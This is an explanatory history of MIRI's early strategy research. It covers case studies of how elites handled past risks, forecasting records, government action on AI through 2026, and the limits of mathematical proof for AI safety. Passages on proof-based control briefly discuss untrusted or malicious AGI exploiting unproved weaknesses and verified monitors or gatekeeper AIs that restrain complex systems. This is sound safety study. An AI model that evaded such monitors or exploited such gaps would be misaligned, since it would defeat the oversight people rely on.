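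| Failure would be a global disaster and success a global benefit | Similar in kind, but much smaller | Similar: about 2 million people a year were dying by 1966 |

Sinick drew his account of the financial crisis from one book, *After the Music Stopped* by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. Blinder blamed a bubble in house and bond prices, heavy borrowing, lax regulation, reckless lending, opaque securities, unreliable credit ratings and pay that rewarded gambling. Sinick concluded that the crisis was a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would deal with AI risk successfully, because it had hurt many powerful people who had failed to foresee and prevent it.

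Sinick thought the same failures could recur with AI. Larry Summers and other officials had ignored warnings about excessive borrowing from Brooksley Born, a financial regulator, which suggested that people in power are prone to overconfidence and neglect unlikely disasters. Some risks were also no agency's responsibility, so each official could leave them to someone else. He expected people who thought AI risk was large to act for their own survival, but people who thought it was small might agree that someone should deal with it and do nothing themselves. This qualifies the fifth feature in the table, because an incentive affects only policymakers who believe in the danger.

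MIRI kept the financial crisis, a failure, as evidence and discounted the success against smallpox, but the table does not show why the crisis should count for more. Neither case matches AGI closely, and nobody said how much weight each feature should have. MIRI mainly argued that the crisis was closer to AI risk in scale than the other cases were. That is hard to accept, because the other cases included a disease that had killed more than 500 million people and a confrontation that could have ended in nuclear war.

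Muehlhauser and Sinick dropped climate change as a case because they thought its expected damage was too small compared with AI's, and because the damage would fall mainly on poor people in poor countries, which gave policymakers much less personal reason to prevent it. Sinick gave more weight to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which leaders made many poor decisions even though a war might have killed them. He argued that if the crisis carried even a 1% chance of all-out nuclear war, their conduct was evidence against trusting elites with AI. MIRI called this a guess from a shallow investigation. The crisis also provides some evidence for the opposite view, since the same leaders did avoid war.

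Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, might have been the best example of success. Governments agreed to phase them down in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Sinick summarised the first 100 pages of one book about the case, and MIRI said only that policymakers may have acted surprisingly fast and that the case deserved more work. A LessWrong reader pointed out that this problem was easier than climate change because banning CFCs cost relatively little, while cutting carbon emissions costs a great deal. Another reader noted that bankers had not wanted the boom before 2008 to end, and that developers close to AGI would be making money too. The six features include policymakers' incentives to solve the problem but leave out what other people earn by continuing, which any later version of the list should have included.

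### Whether warnings would change minds

Earlier in 2013, Muehlhauser had asked on LessWrong whether the world's elites would handle the creation of AI "just fine". He set out an argument for hope, whose basic structure came from Shulman. According to this argument, visible signs will probably precede AI, since performance in most areas of computing improves fairly smoothly. Elites who see the signs will take safety measures, as they did about asteroids, and those measures will be enough. Muehlhauser doubted every step. He put the chance of AI arriving without visible signs at more than 10%, thought elites often failed to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their measures to fall short.

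In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he answered "probably not" and collected other people's opinions, warning that they did not represent any particular group. He also kept gathering material for the policymaker study by listening to audiobooks at double speed and posting relevant passages without analysing them.

Yudkowsky, whom Muehlhauser quoted in *Will AGI surprise the world?* (2014), was more pessimistic about whether signs would lead to action. He rejected forecasts in which some event makes everyone see a truth and then agree with the forecaster about policy. He expected each advance in AI to look to outsiders like one more press release, like the one about IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Commentators would repeat their old opinions about robot overlords or unemployment, and "the same tiny segment" of people would worry about Friendly AI.

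Muehlhauser expected policymakers and funders to begin responding once prestigious AI scientists publicly acknowledged that AI might be two to six decades away, as they had begun responding to CFCs in the late 1970s and to global warming in the late 1980s. He also expected AI experts to think better about the problem when it felt near. But he thought the response would be inadequate. AGI lends itself to arms races, so governments and companies would fail to coordinate well enough even though they knew it was coming. He based this forecast on climate change, which his own study had found to be a poor guide to AGI, and on CFCs, which the study had barely examined. The comparison is a safer guide to when governments notice a danger than to how well they deal with it.

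### Longer case studies and a search for track records

MIRI returned to two of the cases on the 2013 list, and Grace wrote a report of about 70 pages on each. Her report on Szilard gave a different picture of the case from Sinick's, who had dismissed it in a paragraph. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Szilard made several correct predictions some years ahead, including that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any existing one. His patent neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the military's attention, and it is unclear which he intended.

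Szilard had more success persuading other physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published a paper that led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, which was far behind for other reasons. He and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but the committee Roosevelt created in response does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Szilard foresaw the technology and took targeted action, which is the kind of case the planning study lacked. Most of what he did made little difference, which supports the objection Muehlhauser had asked Sinick to develop, although this is one case and covers about a decade.

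The other report was on the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists wrote safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) compared it with AI safety work on six features that Alexander Berger of GiveWell thought made AI safety work look unpromising. Taking the criteria from a sceptic was an improvement on the 2013 work. The danger at Asilomar was fairly new and hard to assess, the response was mostly specific to that danger, and the scientists had little feedback on whether they were reducing it. But leading biologists were already worried, which Grace thought was less true of AI researchers, and nobody had acted years in advance.

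The feared organisms turned out to pose very little risk, so we can't conclude that the conference's rules prevented a disaster. The case is still evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, because every laboratory observed a voluntary pause on some experiments, and firms later followed the rules more strictly than most universities did. In Grace's account, the astronomer Martin Rees suggested that this success might be harder to repeat, since he suspected that agreement had been easier in a small field with little commercial pressure.

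At Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser tried to replace single cases with large collections of forecasts, starting in 2016 with *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that he had searched for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioned a new one, but had learned little of value from any of them.

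Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Others were precise, but the data needed to check them conflicted or no longer existed. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody could tell whether they had been overconfident. Researchers usually had no simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, to compare the forecasts with, so they could not tell whether the forecasters were skilled or the questions were easy. Few forecasters had much incentive to be accurate, since nobody had firm plans to check. Hardly any study could show why some forecasters did better than others, and it was unclear how far results from other fields applied to Open Philanthropy's grants.

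The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research avoided most of these faults, but few of his ten-year forecasts had come due when he published his main results in 2005. Muehlhauser decided that Open Philanthropy should keep recording its own forecasts as numbers and wait. He also observed that most arguments on the subject were anecdotal, with optimists listing forecasts that came true and pessimists listing failures. The 2013 studies share this weakness. Better records of forecasting would still answer only half of his original question, because Szilard forecast well but changed little.

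### The record to December 2026

Governments began to respond roughly as Muehlhauser had projected. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged at Bletchley Park in England that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

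The rest of Muehlhauser's projection, that governments would respond too weakly, also fits so far. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order that had required developers to share safety test results with the federal government. By December 2026 Congress had passed no law to regulate the most capable models, and no international agreement limited how capable they could become. Yudkowsky's general point holds here, because many officials now accept that AI could be catastrophic but don't accept his view of what to do about it.

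In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its research, because it thought technical work on alignment was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. This reversed its 2013 strategy of cutting outreach to focus on mathematics. The new strategy relies on the kind of coordination that Sinick's study had given MIRI some reason to doubt. The Montreal Protocol is the obvious precedent, but AI companies would have to give up the product they are racing to build, whereas the makers of CFCs could sell substitutes.

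## Interviews with engineers and the limits of mathematical proof

If governments respond too weakly to advanced AI, more depends on how developers build it. MIRI hoped to reason mathematically about an AI's design before anyone switched it on, and many people took this as a guarantee that the AI would be safe. In 2013 Muehlhauser explained why no proof can guarantee safety. He then presented his explanation to engineers who build systems that must not fail.

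Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, its specification. Unlike a test, which shows only that a program works on the inputs someone tried, a proof covers every input the specification allows. But a program can meet a flawed specification and still do the wrong thing. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

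### Rabin's encryption

Muehlhauser's October 2013 MIRI post, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, takes its main example from cryptography. In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin described an encryption system whose public key is a number *n*, the product of two secret primes. The sender turns the message into a number, squares it, and transmits the remainder after division by *n*. The recipient, who knows the primes, recovers the message by taking a square root. Rabin proved that anyone else who can do this can also factor *n*.

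For example, suppose *n* is 77 and the chosen number is 10, whose square leaves the remainder 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. A code-breaking method receives only the 23, so its answer can't depend on which of the four was chosen, and about half the time it will return 32 or 45. If it returns 45, subtracting 10 gives 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. The method can therefore be used to factor *n*, so breaking the encryption must be at least as hard as factoring.

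People called such systems "provably secure", and Muehlhauser gave three reasons why the phrase misleads. The first is that Rabin's proof shows only that breaking the system is as hard as factoring large numbers, and nobody had proved that factoring them is hard.

The second is that the formal requirements can omit something an attacker can do. Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, soon noticed that an attacker might trick the recipient into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. The recipient then serves as the code-breaking method in Rabin's proof, which lets the attacker find the factors. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks. Security proofs also usually ignore "side channels", such as the power a computer uses or the radiation it gives off while decrypting.

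The third is that proofs can contain mistakes. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature with a proof of its security. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the signature was easy to break. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error nobody had noticed.

Muehlhauser applied only the second and third weaknesses to AGI. Nobody can be certain that a formal specification of "friendliness" captures everything people care about, or that the reasoning built on it has no errors. He expected this specification to be much harder to write than one for security, because it involves philosophy, at which "humans are notoriously bad". He could have applied the first weakness too, because any proof about a machine depends on assumptions about its hardware and surroundings, and these can turn out to be false just as an assumption about factoring can.

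### The slogan and the word "provably"

The post's slogan about Friendly AI is much less cautious. According to the slogan, Friendly AI might work if people prove it correct, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The argument supports only the first half, because if proof adds confidence, an unproved AI deserves less confidence, but not necessarily none.

The slogan is harder to accept in light of its footnote, where Muehlhauser said he did not expect anyone to verify a whole AGI and suggested that perhaps only the top control layer could be proved correct. Most of the system would then be unproved, so the system would have to fail if the slogan applied to all of it. The slogan and the footnote are compatible only if "it" in the slogan means the control layer. Even then, someone would have to show that a correct top layer can restrain the unproved layers beneath it.

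The best support for the slogan is in another footnote, which Muehlhauser extended on 16 October 2014. He had originally written that he could find no example of Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably Friendly", and that if Yudkowsky had used it, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world. A reader then sent him several passages that might have caused the confusion. In one, from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase.

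Yudkowsky had been clearer in a 2005 mailing list post. He wrote that a proof is not certain, because the axioms might be inconsistent, but that if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, since the steps are not independent sources of failure. This matters for an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself. If each rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting its goals, the goals would have about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand rewrites. Proving each rewrite correct would prevent the risk from accumulating, provided the original specification was right. The slogan is nearly true for such an AI, but this argument does not support it for an AI that changes rarely, or whose mistakes people can notice and reverse.

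### Transparency

Engineers can prove things only about a system they can describe precisely. Muehlhauser had discussed this difficulty in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (August 2013). It describes a common view among specialists that testing a system from outside gives some confidence and that engineers can check more if they can inspect its workings, but that the most useful AI methods are among the hardest to inspect.

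The post compares three families of methods. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers spread across its connections, and people can learn little from these numbers about why it gives a particular answer. Evolutionary algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidate solutions, tend to produce long programs full of irrelevant parts. Logical systems consist of explicit statements with fixed meanings, so people can examine and sometimes verify them. Engineers had already verified all or part of some flight control systems, pacemakers and compilers.

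Muehlhauser also quoted specialists on the limits of verification. John Fox argued in 1993 that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee hazards, and that every real system meets events nobody can predict. Bowen and Hinchey noted in 1995 that even in CICS, a project often cited as a major success, developers had used formal techniques on only about a tenth of the system.

The common view suggests putting extra money into transparent methods. In *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, which announced the post on LessWrong, Muehlhauser invited discussion of where the view is wrong or fails to apply to AGI, and he raised some doubts himself. A system of 200 logical rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a map of how probabilities depend on one another) with 200 nodes. With 100,000 of each, the network might be easier, since a user can at least query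 it for the probability of something. He also wondered how much of a system's transparency comes from the interface people use to inspect it. AI developers mostly ignored the advice to favour transparent methods, and today's leading systems are huge neural networks.

### What the engineers added

The interview most relevant to the proofs post was with Greg Morrisett, a computer scientist at Harvard. MIRI published *Greg Morrisett on Secure and Reliable Systems* (2013) on 5 November, a few weeks after the post. "Yes, I completely agree", Morrisett said of the post. He also thought that redesigning and rewriting a system almost always improves security more than adding protection afterwards. MIRI counted the interview as weak confirmation of its assumptions, which seems right. Morrisett's agreement is good evidence about security and software, but weaker evidence about Friendly AI, which was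 outside his field. The post's main claim was also so cautious that few specialists would have disputed it.

In a later interview, *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (2014), Muehlhauser raised the sceptics' objection that most security problems come from threats nobody thought to put in the specification. Pierce, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, would still bet on the verified system, because writing a specification forces someone to think carefully about what the system should do. He had seen this with Unison, a program that synchronizes copies of files. Its specification required every file to be either up to date or untouched when the program stopped. The program could lose its connection or crash at any moment, so this had to be true at every moment, and the programmers wrote the code differently because of it.

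Pierce also estimated roughly that if a well-made, well-tested but unverified system scores 1 for security, a fully verified operating system scores 8. A finished version of SAFE, a secure computer he was helping to design, might score 4, because his team had proved only models of its central mechanisms and tested larger parts with random inputs. He stopped at 8 because every proof rests on assumptions, for example that the hardware works, which may be false "if the attacker has a hair dryer and physical access to the CPU". To raise the score, designers would have to limit the damage when an assumption fails. Muehlhauser had left the weakness of relying on such assumptions out of his argument about AGI.

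Emil Vassev, a software engineering researcher at the University of Limerick, agreed that 100% safety is impossible, though he guessed formal methods could help reach 99%. In *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Muehlhauser asked what engineers could prove about a self-driving car, given that nobody could formalise "never injure a pedestrian". Vassev proposed rules for particular situations, such as slowing to 20 miles an hour near a school. A car could obey all of these rules and still hit someone. Vassev said nobody could yet formalise ethics or feelings, which supports Muehlhauser's view that friendliness would be the hardest specification to write.

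Gerwin Klein led the verification of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. In his interview with MIRI, he described a design like the control layer in Muehlhauser's footnote. A complex controller flies a drone while a simple, verified one monitors the flight, and if the drone leaves safe limits, the simple controller takes over and lands it. This works because a drone has a safe state that a simple program can recognise. An AGI might not have such a state, and Klein said that nobody can verify a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected, so engineers would have to deal with it more as they deal with people.

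### The later argument over provable safety

Ten years after the proofs post, Tegmark and Omohundro, both physicists by training, made a much bolder case for proof in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that proof is the only way to build AGI that people can be sure of controlling, because even the most intelligent machine cannot prove a falsehood. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy, and one existing checker is only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and the proof that it is safe, and special hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. Humans would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro did not expect the verified programs to be neural networks, which seemed too messy. Neural networks would instead discover knowledge for the verified programs to use.

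They also gave a reason for something like MIRI's slogan. If no proof of safety exists, they wrote, malicious AGIs will very likely find the weaknesses and exploit them. "Very likely" is more plausible here than "definitely", because the claim depends on an able attacker existing.

Critics replied in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has symbols that capture the physical world well enough. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the code was free of certain bugs, and nothing about the landing itself. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI systems for biochemical design to reject anything not provably safe for humans. Proving a new virus safe would require simulating its effects on a human body over years, but one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single very simple cell for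 20 minutes. The critics also asked how a buyer could know that a machine matched the one in the proof.

Defenders answered that this caricatured the proposals, since proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens does not require simulating the body. That aim is realistic, but a list of known pathogens would not stop a new one. A narrower specification makes the proof easier but leaves out more dangers. Tegmark and Omohundro thought it would be easy to prove that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, but even that guarantee would allow entry with a stolen password.

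A British programme is pursuing a more modest version. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), David Dalrymple proposed combining scientific models of the world with proofs. *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez, 2025) reports that ARIA, a government research agency, is spending £59 million on the idea. The money funds a "gatekeeper" AI that would check other AI systems and give numerical safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. Those industries accept a small estimated chance of disaster, so this goal is closer to what Muehlhauser said proofs could offer. In August 2026 ARIA moved this work into a broader research area without cutting any active funding.

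### Which weaknesses remain in 2026

AI has nearly eliminated the third weakness, errors in proofs, wherever someone writes the proof in a language a computer can check. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, verified checker will reject it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a machine-checked version of the proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages and took months to check. Nobody needs to read the machine-checked version to trust the result. A checker would also have caught the mistake in Boldyreva's four pages if anyone had written them in such a language.

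Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running small test programs on enormous numbers of generated inputs. Claude proved that test programs of this kind would exit normally on every input up to a certain size. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Most of these libraries were surely not written with verification in mind. Klein had said in early 2014 that verifying such code was unlikely to be worth the cost, but that this "could change in 5-10 more years", and the project with Theorem came about twelve years later.

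The second weakness remains. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the proofs cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of chip running Linux. Within those limits they rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. A library that passes could still return a wrong answer or leak a password through a side channel. "Does not crash" is also a specification that needs almost no thought and suits nearly any program, and there is no comparable specification for "friendly".

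The lattice results show that the first weakness also remains. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and several new encryption standards rely on the assumption that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme based on lattices. That November, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for some problems about "module lattices", whose extra structure makes encryption more efficient. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows far more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets larger.

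The new attack does not break the current standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that it needs vastly more computation against them than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed. But larger keys would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed, and the panel expected the attack to improve. Any proof that breaking a system is as hard as solving a lattice problem is still valid, but it provides less assurance if the problem is easier than people thought. A proof checker cannot detect this, because it only confirms that conclusions follow from assumptions. The panel recommended combining systems that rest on different mathematics, so that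 one bad assumption does not expose everything. Pierce had given similar advice about hardware.

### The cost of the essays and the plans for 2014

According to MIRI's February 2014 review, an interview took a few hours of staff time, a short analysis post took 5 to 25 hours, and an in-depth one took 10 to 60. If those ranges held for all 23 posts of 2013, they took between 160 and 890 hours, or about one to six months of one person's full-time work. Muehlhauser concluded that interviews were a very efficient way to meet some of his goals. They were good for meeting researchers, and Pierce and Klein supplied estimates and designs that Muehlhauser could hardly have worked out alone. But most of his questions went to people who already believed in formal methods, and a few hours with each could not test MIRI's assumptions rigorously.

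His remark that ten doctoral theses might yield one two-to-one update shows how much work he thought remained. Someone who starts at even odds reaches 67% after one such update. Reaching 94% takes four updates, or forty theses, if each update takes ten theses and the evidence is independent.

Muehlhauser planned at least four interviews a month in 2014, up from fewer than three a month in the second half of 2013. The interviews continued at least until June. MIRI's *Suresh Jagannathan on higher-order program verification* (2014) appeared on 30 April. Besides Pierce's, the May interviews included *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014), with a NASA researcher, and one on getting the public to help verify software, which Galois announced in *Crowd-sourcing Software Verification*. *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014) followed on 23 June.

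He also planned more exposition. He proposed choosing topics by asking intelligent critics what troubled them, then writing an explanation and going back to see whether the objection remained. This was a better test than counting page views, but there is no sign that MIRI applied it systematically.

Muehlhauser planned to write short descriptions of AI strategy research projects for students. Many graduate students had asked for topics, and some advisers had told him they spent a lot of time finding good ones. Conversations with FHI had already helped lead Nick Beckstead to write a philosophy dissertation on shaping the far future. Muehlhauser meant to wait until *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and to publish a reading guide so that more people would finish the book. The guide appeared in 2014 as a series of posts for an online reading group. The posts suggested topics for further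 research, some from a list by Muehlhauser.
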